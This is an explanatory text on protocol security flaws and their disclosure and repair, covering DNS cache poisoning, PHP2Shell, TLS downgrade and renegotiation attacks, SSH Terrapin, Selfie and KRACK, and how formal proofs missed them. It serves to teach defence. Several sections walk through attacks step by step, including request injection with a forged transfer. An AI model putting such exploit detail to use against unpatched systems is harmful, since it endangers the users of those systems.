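In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Riverside and Tsinghua University showed how to find a resolver's open port, using an attack they named SAD DNS. A computer normally returns an error message when a packet reaches a closed port, and Linux capped the number of these messages per second. The attacker sends the resolver a batch of packets that appear to come from the genuine DNS server, each to a different port, then sends one packet from the attacker's own address to a port that is certainly closed.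 If all the ports in the batch were closed, the error messages have reached the cap and the attacker gets no reply. If one was open, the resolver can still send an error message to the attacker. Repeating this narrows the search to a single port. Because the leak was in the operating system, separately written resolvers shared it when they ran on the same system. Linux developers responded by making the cap unpredictable.

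Resolvers have also lost their randomness through ordinary bugs. The CERT/CC notice lists weak transaction numbers that Amit Klein found in BIND and Microsoft's DNS server in 2007. In October 2025, BIND's maintainers fixed a random number generator that could let an attacker predict both the port and the transaction number. They also fixed a flaw that let BIND accept some records it had not requested. The maintainers of Unbound, an independently written resolver, fixed a similar weakness at the same time.

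DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the protocol, is a stronger defence because it adds digital signatures to DNS records. The owner of a domain signs its records with a private key. The parent domain's signature authenticates the matching public key, and so on up to the root. A resolver that checks signatures rejects a forged record even if the attacker has guessed the port and transaction number.

DNSSEC is difficult to roll out because it protects a lookup only if the domain has signed its records and the resolver checks the signatures. The first adopters therefore gain little from their work. Operators of the root began signing it in 2010, but in 2025 most domains were still unsigned and most people used resolvers that did not check signatures.

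Dagon and colleagues argued for interim measures, such as randomly mixing upper and lower case in the name a resolver asks for. Servers normally copy the name into their reply unchanged, so each letter adds one bit for the attacker to guess. A name with 12 letters makes forgery 4,096 times harder, but 163.com gains very little because it has only three letters.

### PHP2Shell, a flaw in one codebase

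In October 2026, another large coordinated disclosure went less well. It concerned PHP2Shell, a pair of implementation flaws in the engine of PHP, the language most websites use for server-side code. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on the server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. In one, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at a precise moment left behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid. In the other, a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

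Releasing the PHP fix was complicated even though PHP has a single codebase. The project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from Linux distributions, hosting companies and prebuilt packages, Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, explained in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that close to 100 vendors were preparing the fix under embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. CERT contacted a similar number, 150, about the DNS flaw.

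The memory-limit problem was discovered very differently from Kaminsky's flaw. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz sent further ways to exploit it on 24 August.

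The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. On 20 October, their official identifiers began circulating online, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-to-run software packages, published the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

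Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks in progress, and that the disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a successful attack. The attempts are well documented. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the patches, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several other companies also saw attempts. But an attempt is a weak reason to end an embargo, because somebody is always probing software as common as PHP.

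The repair was also incomplete. Dusch had told Barnes that the same pattern occurred in many places and that missing even one would be a problem. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### Could the 2008 method still work?

Moussouris argues that every additional finder makes a leak more likely, and that the research community is now too large to keep quiet by asking politely. The number of insiders can't be the whole explanation, since a comparably large group of vendors kept the DNS flaw secret until the patches were out. The bigger change is that outsiders can now find a flaw from a small hint. Lorenc says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP, and that the company found the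 flaw that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". Lorenc had a motive to stress how easy it was, because that helped to justify the early release, but Calif and OpenAI had reported the same fault on the same day, which makes the story believable.

Preparing patches in private still looks feasible, though riskier, and the PHP vendors did it for ten weeks. The month of silence that Kaminsky wanted after the patches no longer looks feasible, because it depended on a fix that did not reveal the attack and on few people having the skill and patience to work out the attack from the fix. Dusch told Barnes that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an attack much faster than before. A design flaw may be more exposed than a coding error, because an attacker can look for it in the public specification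 without any vendor's code.

Vendors would therefore have to assume that attackers will understand the flaw within hours of the release, and set up other defences before it. The PHP team partly did this by giving Cloudflare and other firewall companies time to write rules that blocked the attack on sites that had not yet updated. Such filters would be harder to write for Kaminsky's attack, since a forged DNS reply with the right numbers looks like a genuine one. In Faber's data, 62% of servers were vulnerable when measurement began, and about half still were a week later.

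## How did TLS renegotiation and downgrade attacks succeed against correct software?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects web pages, email and many other kinds of traffic. The current standard, published in July 2026, is Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. The protocol is meant to ensure that the client can verify which server it has reached and that outsiders cannot read the data or change it unnoticed, even if an attacker controls the whole network.

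These goals all depend on the handshake. In versions up to TLS 1.2, the client first sends a ClientHello message containing a random value and a list of the cipher suites (named combinations of algorithms) it supports. The server picks a suite and replies with its own random value and a certificate, which ties its public key to its name. The two then agree on a shared secret. Finally, each sends a Finished message containing a checksum of all the handshake messages it has seen, keyed with the new secret. If an attacker has altered a message, the checksums don't match and the connection ends.

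Rescorla also states the goal that an attacker should not be able to make the parties negotiate different parameters from those they would otherwise have chosen.

### The 2009 renegotiation attack

TLS used to let either side start a new handshake at any time on an open connection. A server might do this to ask a user for a certificate. The new handshake was encrypted with the old keys, but nothing in it referred to the old handshake, so a server could not check that it was still dealing with the same client. *Renegotiating TLS* (Ray and Dispensa, 2009) showed how an attacker could use this gap to insert data before another client's request.

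Suppose that a customer who is logged in to a bank's website asks to see their balance, and that the attacker sits between them and the bank. In simplified form, the attack goes like this:

1. The customer's browser sends a ClientHello, which the attacker intercepts and holds back.
2. The attacker opens a separate TLS connection to the bank and completes a handshake. The bank accepts this because web users normally identify themselves later, with a password or cookie.
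3. Over that connection, the attacker sends the beginning of a request and stops in the middle of the second line:

```
GET /transfer?to=attacker&amount=500 HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: 
```

4. The attacker sends the customer's ClientHello through the same connection. The bank's server treats it as a request to renegotiate.
5. The attacker relays the rest of the handshake in both directions. The browser sees an ordinary first handshake with the bank's genuine certificate.
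6. The browser and the server switch to new keys, which the attacker does not know.
7. The browser sends its request, and the server appends it to the unfinished one:

```
GET /transfer?to=attacker&amount=500 HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: GET /balance HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Cookie: session=7f3a91
```

Web servers ignore headers they do not recognise, so the server ignores the customer's real request line, which it reads as part of the X-Ignore header. The customer's cookie, which proves that they have logged in, now authorises the transfer, even though the attacker has not read the cookie or broken any encryption.

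Ray and Dispensa demonstrated renegotiation attacks on then-recent versions of Apache and Microsoft's web server, with a variety of clients. The flaw affected both servers, whereas the later Heartbleed bug did not affect Microsoft's.

Some servers triggered the renegotiation themselves. When a site required user certificates for only some pages, the server had to read the request to determine whether it needed one. If so, it renegotiated, obtained the certificate and applied it to the request it already held, because HTTP had no mechanism for making the client resend the request.

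For servers, this was a permitted flaw, since a server could refuse to renegotiate and still conform. Clients had no equivalent option. The browser in the example took part in one normal handshake, so it could not have detected the attack no matter how carefully it was written.

### Tying the new handshake to the old one

Bortzmeyer (2010), in *RFC 5746*, pointed out that repairing this flaw required a change to the protocol. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010), also known as RFC 5746, made that change. Both sides now save the 12-byte checksums from the two Finished messages. When a client renegotiates, it must include its own saved checksum in the ClientHello, and the server must reply with both. In a first handshake, the extension's checksum field is empty.

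This stops the attack at step 4. The customer's browser is making its first handshake, so it sends an empty field. The server requires the checksum from the attacker's handshake, so it aborts. The attacker knows the missing 12 bytes but cannot add them to the browser's message, because the browser's Finished checksum would no longer match what the server had received.

The standard was ready quickly. Ray and Dispensa's paper is dated 4 November 2009, and in *TLS renegotiation issue* Rescorla promised the working group a draft of "the obvious fix" the next morning. The RFC Editor announced RFC 5746 on 12 February 2010, 100 days after the date of the paper. By comparison, unpredictable ports took about six months to become a DNS standard after Kaminsky's announcement, although they needed no new messages.

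Deploying the fix everywhere was harder. Some old servers wrongly broke off the handshake when they received an unknown extension. Rescorla and colleagues therefore let clients announce their support by listing a fake cipher suite, since servers reliably ignored unknown ones. A bigger difficulty was that an updated client could not tell whether a server without the fix was vulnerable or was harmless because it never renegotiated. Disconnecting from all such servers would have cut off many harmless ones. Rescorla and colleagues concluded that no client behaviour could guarantee both security and full compatibility during the transition.

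Servers were in a better position because their operators could turn renegotiation off at once. This protected even old clients that nobody could update, as long as every server they visited refused to renegotiate. If an old server still renegotiated and nobody could reconfigure it, clients could avoid the attack only by not connecting to it.

Even with the extension, either side could present a different certificate during renegotiation, and many applications received all the data as one stream, with no sign of where the certificate had changed. A later attack, the triple handshake, bypassed the extension. TLS 1.3 removed renegotiation.

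### FREAK, a coding error that many clients shared

A downgrade attack makes two parties use a weaker protocol version or algorithm than the strongest they both support. TLS was open to such attacks partly because American export rules in the 1990s restricted strong encryption. SSL 3.0 (the predecessor of TLS) and TLS 1.0 therefore included "export" cipher suites with keys of at most 512 bits. The government relaxed the rules in 2000 and browsers stopped offering these suites, but many servers still accepted them. In 2015, researchers published two ways to make a modern browser use a 512-bit key.

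FREAK, the first, involved RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In an ordinary RSA handshake, the client encrypts a secret with the public key in the server's certificate. In an export handshake, the server also sends a message containing a signed, temporary 512-bit key. The attacker asked the server for an export handshake and passed this message to a client that had asked for an ordinary handshake. A correct client rejects the message because it never belongs in an ordinary RSA handshake, but many clients accepted it and encrypted their secret with the weak key. Factoring the key took hours, but servers often reused the same key for days.

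This was a common implementation flaw. OpenSSL and TLS libraries from Apple, Microsoft and IBM all had it, which left most mobile and desktop browsers vulnerable. The standard gave a message sequence for each type of handshake, and programmers had to write code that could handle them all. Several teams made the same mistake in combining the sequences, much as Knight and Leveson's students had repeatedly made errors in the same parts of the geometry. Firefox used a different library and was not vulnerable, so its users did benefit from diversity.

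### Logjam, which needed no coding error

The second attack, Logjam, worked on clients that followed the standard. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues first published it in 2015 and describe it in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019). Logjam targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the server chooses a prime p, a base g and a secret number b, and sends p, g and gᵇ mod p (the remainder when gᵇ is divided by p). The client chooses a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p. Both can now compute the shared secret, gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper would have to work out a or b, which is infeasible if p is long enough but feasible if p is only 512 bits.

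The server signs p, g, gᵇ mod p and the two random values. It does not sign the name of the cipher suite, and the export version of this message has exactly the same format as the ordinary one. The attack takes advantage of both facts:

1. The client offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the attacker changes the offer to the export version.
2. The server accepts, and signs a message containing a 512-bit prime.
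3. The attacker changes the server's reply to name the ordinary version, and forwards the signed message untouched.
4. The client checks the signature, which is genuine, and continues with the short prime.
5. The attacker computes b and then the shared secret.

The Finished messages should expose this, because the client and server have seen different handshakes. But the checksum is keyed with the shared secret, which the weak keys fail to protect. After step 5 the attacker knows that secret and can forge the message the client expects.

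Most of the work in finding b depends only on p, so an attacker can do it in advance. Adrian and colleagues needed about a week for each prime, using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores and then a cluster of 36 machines. By 2017, better software and hardware had reduced this to about two days. Once the advance work was done, finding b for each connection took about 70 seconds. Browsers normally give up sooner, but the attacker could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it warning messages, which reset its timer and had no other effect.

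The attack threatened 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains, and 3.4% of all web servers with certificates that browsers trusted. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82% used a single prime that was built into many versions of Apache, and another 10% used a second prime. The remaining 8% used 463 different primes, which would have taken the same machines almost nine years at a week each.

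The diversity that helped here was in the primes, not the programs. The same reasoning applies to longer keys. Adrian and colleagues estimated that hardware costing roughly $13 million could process one 1,024-bit prime a year. Processing the most widely used one would have allowed passive eavesdropping on about 18% of the popular sites, without any downgrade.

Leaving the cipher suite out of the server's signature was a flaw that the standard required, and clients would have rejected a signature that included it. The damage also depended on servers that still accepted export suites and clients that accepted primes of any length, both of which the standard permitted but did not require. This made the repair much easier than RFC 5746. The major browsers began to reject short primes, which required no change to the protocol or the servers.

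### POODLE and the habit of retrying

An attacker can also cause a downgrade without altering any handshake messages. To choose a TLS version, the client offers the newest one it supports, and an older server answers with an older one. But some servers had bugs that made them drop the connection instead. Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) explains that nearly all browsers therefore retried failed connections with older versions, going back as far as SSL 3.0, which was almost 18 years old.

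An attacker on the network could block each connection attempt until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. The Finished messages did not expose the downgrade, because each retry was a new connection in which the browser actually offered only the older version.

Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, showed what an attacker gained from a downgrade to SSL 3.0. The protocol usually encrypted data in blocks, often of 16 bytes, and added padding to fill the last one. The last byte of the padding gave its length, and the message authentication code did not cover the padding. If a 16-byte last block was entirely padding, the server checked only that its final byte was 15.

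To decrypt a block Cᵢ, the server applies the cipher's decryption function D and XORs the result with the previous encrypted block, which gives the plaintext Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁. The attacker copies a block that contains part of a login cookie over the padding block Cₙ. The server accepts the message only if D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cₙ₋₁ happens to end in 15, which occurs about once in 256 attempts. When it does, the attacker can calculate:

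last byte of Pᵢ = 15 ⊕ last byte of Cₙ₋₁ ⊕ last byte of Cᵢ₋₁

The attacker has seen everything on the right-hand side, so this reveals one byte of the cookie. A script on another web page makes the browser send requests until the attacker recovers that byte, then shifts the cookie along by one byte to recover the next. A 16-character cookie takes about 4,000 requests.

SSL 3.0's block encryption required the flaw of unprotected padding. The only alternative was RC4, which leaked information in other ways, so Möller and colleagues concluded that the protocol had no secure cipher suites left. The retries are harder to classify, because the standard did not call for them. Browser makers had all adopted the same workaround for faulty servers, presumably because users would have blamed the browser when a site did not load.

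Möller and colleagues recommended turning off SSL 3.0 or having browsers add a special value to every retry. An updated server that receives this value refuses the connection if it supports a newer protocol version than the retry offers. The value has no effect unless both the browser and the server have been updated.

### How TLS 1.3 resists downgrades

In TLS 1.3, a server that uses a certificate signs the entire handshake up to that point, including the client's offer and the server's choice. Logjam fails against this because the client's record of the handshake differs from the one the server signed. An attacker who breaks the session's keys still can't forge the signature without the certificate's private key.

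That protects only connections that use TLS 1.3, so an attacker might try to force both sides back to TLS 1.2. To prevent this, a TLS 1.3 server that agrees to use TLS 1.2 must end its random value with eight fixed bytes, the letters "DOWNGRD" followed by a byte with the value 1. A TLS 1.3 client that finds these bytes must abort, because they show that the server supports TLS 1.3. This also works against forced retries, which the Finished messages could not detect. In a TLS 1.2 Diffie-Hellman handshake, the attacker cannot remove the marker because the server's signature covers the random values, although it leaves out the cipher suite.

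The marker has several gaps. Rescorla warns that it gives no protection in an older RSA handshake, in which the client encrypts a secret with the key in the certificate, because that handshake includes no signature over the random values. The marker also depends on programmers to implement it, and a test recorded in Mozilla's bug tracker found a server that left it out when agreeing to TLS 1.0 or 1.1. A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.2 has no reason to send a marker, so the client gets whatever security TLS 1.2 provides.

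Removing old versions is more reliable than detecting when an attacker has forced a connection back to them. The 2026 standard forbids TLS 1.0 and 1.1. TLS 1.2 remains usable, but Bortzmeyer (2026) reports in *RFC 9851* that it will receive no new features. Rescorla advises against retrying with older versions but does not prohibit it, so a browser can do it and still conform.

### Terrapin, the same kind of gap in SSH

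Secure Shell (SSH), which administrators use to log in to servers and manage them remotely, had two weaknesses much like those in TLS. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, found that the server's signature covered a fixed list of handshake messages instead of the whole exchange, and that SSH did not restart its packet numbering when encryption began.

Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives. It uses these counts to check encrypted packets but never transmits them. If an attacker deletes an encrypted packet, the two sides' counts no longer match and the next packet fails the check. To avoid this, the attacker inserts a harmless message, called IGNORE, before encryption starts. The client discards the message but still counts it, and the handshake signature does not cover it. The client's count is now one too high. The attacker then deletes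 the server's first encrypted packet, so the counts match again and the client accepts the second packet as if it were the first.

The renegotiation attack added text to the beginning of a conversation, whereas Terrapin removes text from it. The first encrypted packet often lists the optional features that the server supports. Without it, the client may use a weaker signature algorithm to log in, or turn off a defence that hides the timing of keystrokes. For most users the harm stopped there, but additional bugs in the AsyncSSH library let an attacker with an account on the same server log its users in to a session that the attacker controlled.

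About 71.6% of SSH servers on the Internet supported a vulnerable encryption mode. Bäumer and colleagues notified 33 vendors in October and November 2023, and 28 of them had released patches by February 2024.

TLS 1.3 nearly made the same mistake. In 2015, Fournet noticed that a draft no longer reset its sequence numbers and described a similar attack, so the designers restored the reset. SSH went without one for another eight years. Terrapin exploits encryption modes that developers added to SSH in 2012 and 2013, and the original modes were not vulnerable. One of the added modes, ChaCha20-Poly1305, depends on no running state except the packet count, which the attacker can shift.

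In September 2026, three years after finding the flaw, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann examined whether the modes unaffected by Terrapin were secure. In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026), they analysed eight modes against attackers who could see only encrypted traffic, who also knew the text, or who could choose it. One of the original modes, which combines block encryption with a separate authentication code, withstood the first two kinds of attacker but not the third, for which the researchers devised a new attack. Only AES-GCM was secure against all three. SSH already includes it, so many administrators can switch to it by changing a setting.

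## Can a security proof find such flaws before attackers do?

The protocol rules that allowed the TLS renegotiation attack had been public for more than a decade when Ray and Dispensa described it. Researchers in formal protocol analysis look for such flaws by reasoning mathematically about the design, and they found a serious attack on TLS 1.3 about two years before the standard was published. But in 2017 two researchers broke WPA2, the main Wi-Fi security protocol, 12 years after others had published a security proof for its handshake.

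### A model, an attacker and a goal

A proof about a protocol starts from a model, which lists the states each participant can be in and what it does when a message arrives. The proof also needs an attacker. Most models use the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the whole network and can read, block, change and invent messages, but cannot decrypt anything without the key. Finally, the researchers write down a goal, a logical statement that must hold in every possible run of the protocol. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, give a simple example:

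∀ user, key, t₁: Installed(user, key) at t₁ ⇒ ¬∃ t₂: K(key) at t₂

Here K(key) means that the attacker knows the key. If a user installs a key at any time t₁, the attacker must not know it at any time t₂, earlier or later.

Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool that tries to prove a goal by assuming the opposite. Here, it starts from the assumption that the attacker knows an installed key, then works backwards through the model's rules to find how that could have happened. The goal holds if every route ends in a contradiction. If a route leads back to a possible starting point, Tamarin prints the steps of that route, which form an attack on the model. Some searches never finish, so researchers often have to prove smaller statements, or lemmas, first. ProVerif, another widely used tool, translates the protocol into logical clauses about what the attacker can learn. It simplifies some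 details to speed up the search, so it sometimes reports an attack that could not happen.

Both tools can analyze an unlimited number of simultaneous connections, which testing cannot do. They can also expose a flaw that every conforming program shares, because the researchers compare the specification's rules with a separately stated goal. Knight and Leveson's experiment had no such independent check. But people still choose which rules and goals to model, and several attacks have exploited parts they left out.

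### The triple handshake attack

*Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2014) revived the renegotiation attack by exploiting a second TLS feature, session resumption. To save time, a client and server that have completed a handshake can keep its master secret, from which they derive their keys. When they reconnect, a short handshake confirms that both still have it. The server does not send its certificate again, because nobody else is supposed to know the master secret.

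Up to TLS 1.2, both sides computed that secret as follows:

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret", client random + server random)

The function PRF mixes its inputs into an unpredictable value. In an RSA handshake, the pre-master secret is the value the client encrypts with the server's public key. Nothing in the formula depends on who the server is, so an attacker who runs a website can give two connections the same master secret.

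Suppose a bank identifies a customer by a certificate in the customer's browser, and the customer visits the attacker's site, which has a valid certificate for its own name.

1. The browser sends the attacker a ClientHello. The attacker forwards it to the bank and returns the bank's reply, so both connections have the same random values.
2. The attacker replaces the bank's certificate with the site's own. The browser encrypts the pre-master secret for the attacker, who decrypts it and encrypts it again for the bank.
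3. The attacker completes both handshakes. The master secrets are now the same, but the Finished checksums differ because the two handshakes contained different certificates.
4. The browser later reconnects and asks to resume its session. The attacker passes this short handshake between the browser and the bank unchanged. It contains no certificates, so the Finished checksums are now the same as well.
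5. The attacker, who still knows the keys, sends the bank a request to transfer money. The bank's server responds by starting a renegotiation and asking for a client certificate.
6. The attacker relays this third handshake. The browser proves the customer's identity, and the server attributes the earlier request to the customer.

The repair in RFC 5746 makes both sides compare the checksums from the previous handshake. This check would have stopped the attacker after step 3, but step 4 makes the checksums match. The Google engineer Adam Langley wrote in *TLS Triple Handshakes* (ImperialViolet, 2014) that the TLS handshake "hashes in too little information, and always has".

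A similar trick works with Diffie-Hellman. Say the bank's server sends the public value P = gᵇ mod p. The attacker forwards P to the browser but replaces the modulus with p′ = P(P − 1). Since P² − P equals p′, P² and every higher power of P leave the same remainder as P when divided by p′. The browser therefore computes P whatever secret number it picks. The attacker then sends g to the server as the client's public value, and the server computes gᵇ mod p, which is also P. A browser could detect this by checking that the modulus is prime, but Bhargavan and colleagues found that no mainstream TLS library did a full check, because it was too slow.

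The attack works only if the customer is willing to use the same certificate on both sites and the browser accepts the server's identity changing from the attacker's to the bank's in step 6. Most of the clients that Bhargavan and colleagues tested accepted the change silently. Browser makers could fix that immediately by refusing such changes, and some did. Preventing the two connections from sharing a master secret was harder, because the standard gave clients and servers no way to do so with RSA.

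Researchers had already published several security proofs for TLS, and the attack contradicted none of them. Most covered neither resumption nor renegotiation. One covered only resumption and another only renegotiation, but the attack needs both. A proof for miTLS, a TLS library written to be verified, covered both but left the application to handle a change of identity between handshakes. In their talk *Triple Handshake*, Bhargavan, Kohlweiss and colleagues (2015) described the existing theorems as "mostly for small simplified models of TLS".

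### The extended master secret

The permanent repair, RFC 7627, came 18 months after the attack became public. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, changed the formula to:

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

The session hash is a fingerprint of every handshake message from the ClientHello to the client's key exchange message, including the certificates. In step 2 of the attack, the browser's handshake includes the attacker's certificate and the bank's does not, so their session hashes differ. The browser and the bank therefore end up with different master secrets, and the attacker can no longer relay the short handshake in step 4. A formal analysis of the new design accompanied the repair.

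Both sides must support the extension. If one does not, the other should end the connection, though it may continue for compatibility. A client that resumes an unprotected session must turn off renegotiation. SSL 3.0 cannot use the repair because it has no extensions.

The session hash also leaves out anything sent after the client's key exchange message. Bhargavan and colleagues warned that new attacks might become possible if a later extension put important information in those later messages. Their example was session tickets, which a server can issue near the end of a handshake for use in resumption. They knew of no attack that exploited this gap.

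### Analysing TLS 1.3 as a draft

Most analysis of earlier TLS versions came after they were in use. The designers of TLS 1.3 published their drafts while they could still change them, and invited researchers to analyse them. In 2016, Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe published a Tamarin model of the tenth draft, and its main handshakes met their goals. They then added a feature the working group was planning, which would let a server ask for a client's certificate after the handshake, and found an attack using Tamarin.

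The attack begins much like the triple handshake. Alice connects to a server run by Charlie, who connects to Bob. The two connections have different keys this time, but Charlie gives Alice's session the same label that Bob gave Charlie's. When Alice resumes, Charlie resumes with Bob and copies the random values across. Bob then asks for a certificate, and Charlie passes the request to Alice. Alice signs a hash of the handshake messages. Because the hash includes the labels and random values but nothing that depends on the keys, the signature is also valid on Charlie's connection to Bob. Charlie forwards it, and Bob accepts Charlie as Alice. In the triple handshake attack, the attacker loses access after the renegotiation, but here Charlie knows the keys and can continue to act as Alice.

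The working group made the signature cover the Finished messages, which do depend on the keys. Nobody had deployed the feature, so this took only a change to the draft. RFC 5746 and RFC 7627, by contrast, had to accommodate old servers.

Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe, joined by Jonathan Hoyland, published a much fuller model in 2017. It covered the 21st draft and let the protocol's different handshakes follow one another in almost any order, so it included the combination of features that earlier TLS proofs had missed. They proved most of the draft's claimed security properties. They also found that a client that sends its certificate late gets no confirmation that the server has accepted it, so the two can disagree about whether the client has proved its identity. This could mislead an application, though an attacker gains nothing from it directly. Other teams analysed the drafts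 with different tools, including ProVerif. The final standard came out in August 2018.

### Selfie, a client that talks to itself

Eight months later, researchers found an attack on TLS 1.3 that these proofs had not covered. Two devices can identify each other with a pre-shared key, a secret they agree on in advance, instead of certificates. The reasoning, according to *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), is that if only the client and the server know the key, each can assume that anyone who uses it is the other.

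Drucker and Gueron showed in *Selfie* that this assumption can fail when each device acts as both client and server. Suppose two backup machines, A and B, share one key. A opens a connection to B, but the attacker sends A's messages back to A. A's server software has the key, so it answers correctly, and A's client software treats the connection as one to B. The attacker never learns the key and cannot read the traffic. However, if A asks "Do you have a copy of this file?", A itself will answer yes, and A may then delete the only copy.

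The proofs had modelled each key as belonging to one client and one server, with fixed roles. Kobeissi, who had worked on one of the analyses, was not surprised that they missed Selfie, because they had concentrated on classes of attack that could do far more damage (*selfie attack*, 2019). That priority was reasonable, but someone who reads only that TLS 1.3 has a proof of mutual authentication would not know that the proof is restricted to keys used in this way.

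The same problem affects larger groups. *Guidance for External PSK Usage in TLS* (Housley, 2020) describes three devices, A, B and C, that share a key. If A tries to reach B, an attacker can redirect the messages to C, and A completes the handshake as if C were B. If C supports weaker algorithms than B, the attacker has also downgraded the connection. Selfie is the special case in which A and C are the same device.

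Selfie is a permitted flaw because users can avoid it by giving each pair of devices its own key and fixing which one is the client, but TLS 1.3 did not require either precaution. A later extension lets devices derive separate keys from the shared key and their identities, so that they reject reflected messages.

### KRACK and the reset counter

WPA2 replaced WEP, whose keystreams repeated because its nonce was too short. WPA2 uses a 48-bit counter as the nonce and increases it with each packet. At the packet rate that exhausted WEP's nonces in 11 hours, this counter would last about 21,000 years. The design is safe as long as the counter never goes back while the key stays the same.

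When a device joins a network, it and the access point begin with a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password. They then exchange four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The client sends its own random number. Both sides can now derive a session key from the two numbers and the shared secret.
3. The access point confirms that it has the session key and sends a second key, which all clients use for broadcasts.
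4. The client confirms, installs the session key and starts its packet counter at zero.

Radio messages often get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if it does not receive message 4. The standard had the client accept the repeated message and install the key again, which reset the counter to zero.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, which exploits this rule. The attacker gets between the two devices, typically by imitating the access point on another radio channel, and blocks message 4. The client has already installed its key and starts sending data. The access point resends message 3, the attacker lets it through, and the client resets its counter, so its next packets reuse the keystreams of the first ones.

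Suppose the client encrypts the words GET and PAY with the same three keystream bytes, 9C 31 E7. All bytes here are in hexadecimal.

| | First message | Second message | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GET | PAY | |
| Plaintext | 47 45 54 | 50 41 59 | 17 04 0D |
| Encrypted | DB 74 B3 | CC 70 BE | 17 04 0D |

As with WEP, XORing the encrypted bytes of the two messages cancels the keystream, which here leaves 17 04 0D. An attacker who guesses that the first message is GET (47 45 54) can XOR it with 17 04 0D to recover the second, PAY (50 41 59), without learning the key.

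The damage from nonce reuse depends on which of three encryption methods the network uses. According to Cremers and colleagues, an attacker can decrypt and replay messages with all three. The attacker can also forge messages in one direction with TKIP, the oldest method, and in both directions with GCMP, the newest.

### Systems that broke the rule

Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by refusing to accept message 3 a second time. Diversity helped in this case only because some implementations did not conform. Both systems were still vulnerable to a variant of the attack that targeted the key for broadcasts.

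Linux and Android 6 fared worst. The standard suggested erasing the session key from memory after installing it, normally a sensible precaution. The Wi-Fi software on these systems did so, and when message 3 arrived again, it installed the all-zero key left in memory. An attacker could then decrypt the traffic without guessing any of its contents. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that no other major implementation had this problem. The standard caused the reinstallation, but the all-zero key was an implementation flaw, even though it began with the standard's advice.

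KRACK was easier to repair than most flaws that a specification requires. A patched client can still accept and answer the repeated message without reinstalling its key or resetting its counter. The access point can't detect the change, so operators could update clients one at a time, as they had with DNS resolvers in 2008.

### Why the 2005 proof remained true

In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls a question from a PhD defence in July 2016 about whether WPA2 was really secure. The answer was that it seemed so, because it had gone 14 years without an attack and was "proven secure".

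*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves the parts of the Wi-Fi login process correct separately, using a logic designed for combining such results. It shows that the four-message handshake gives the client and access point a fresh secret key and assures each of the other's identity, even if an attacker alters or replays messages. KRACK does not contradict this, because the two devices agree on the key throughout the attack and the attacker does not know it.

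Other researchers had proved that WPA2's encryption was secure as long as nonces never repeated. The handshake was supposed to prevent repeats, but the 2005 proof did not show that it did. Green concluded that people had studied the two components closely but separately, and that apparently nobody had looked closely at how they connected.

Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, each enough on its own to hide KRACK. The model did not represent the encryption's properties. It left out the packet counters, except for a sequence number for the broadcast key, which was assumed only to increase. It also represented each handshake as a fixed sequence of messages, without the loop that lets a client receive message 3 twice.

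KRACK also complicates the strict test for a specification-level flaw, which requires an attack to violate a stated goal. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* examines whether attacks like KRACK break the properties that the standard requires or show that those properties are insufficient. KRACK does not break the handshake's main goals, key secrecy and authentication. It still passes the test because it violates a stated goal of WPA2 as a whole, which is to keep data confidential.

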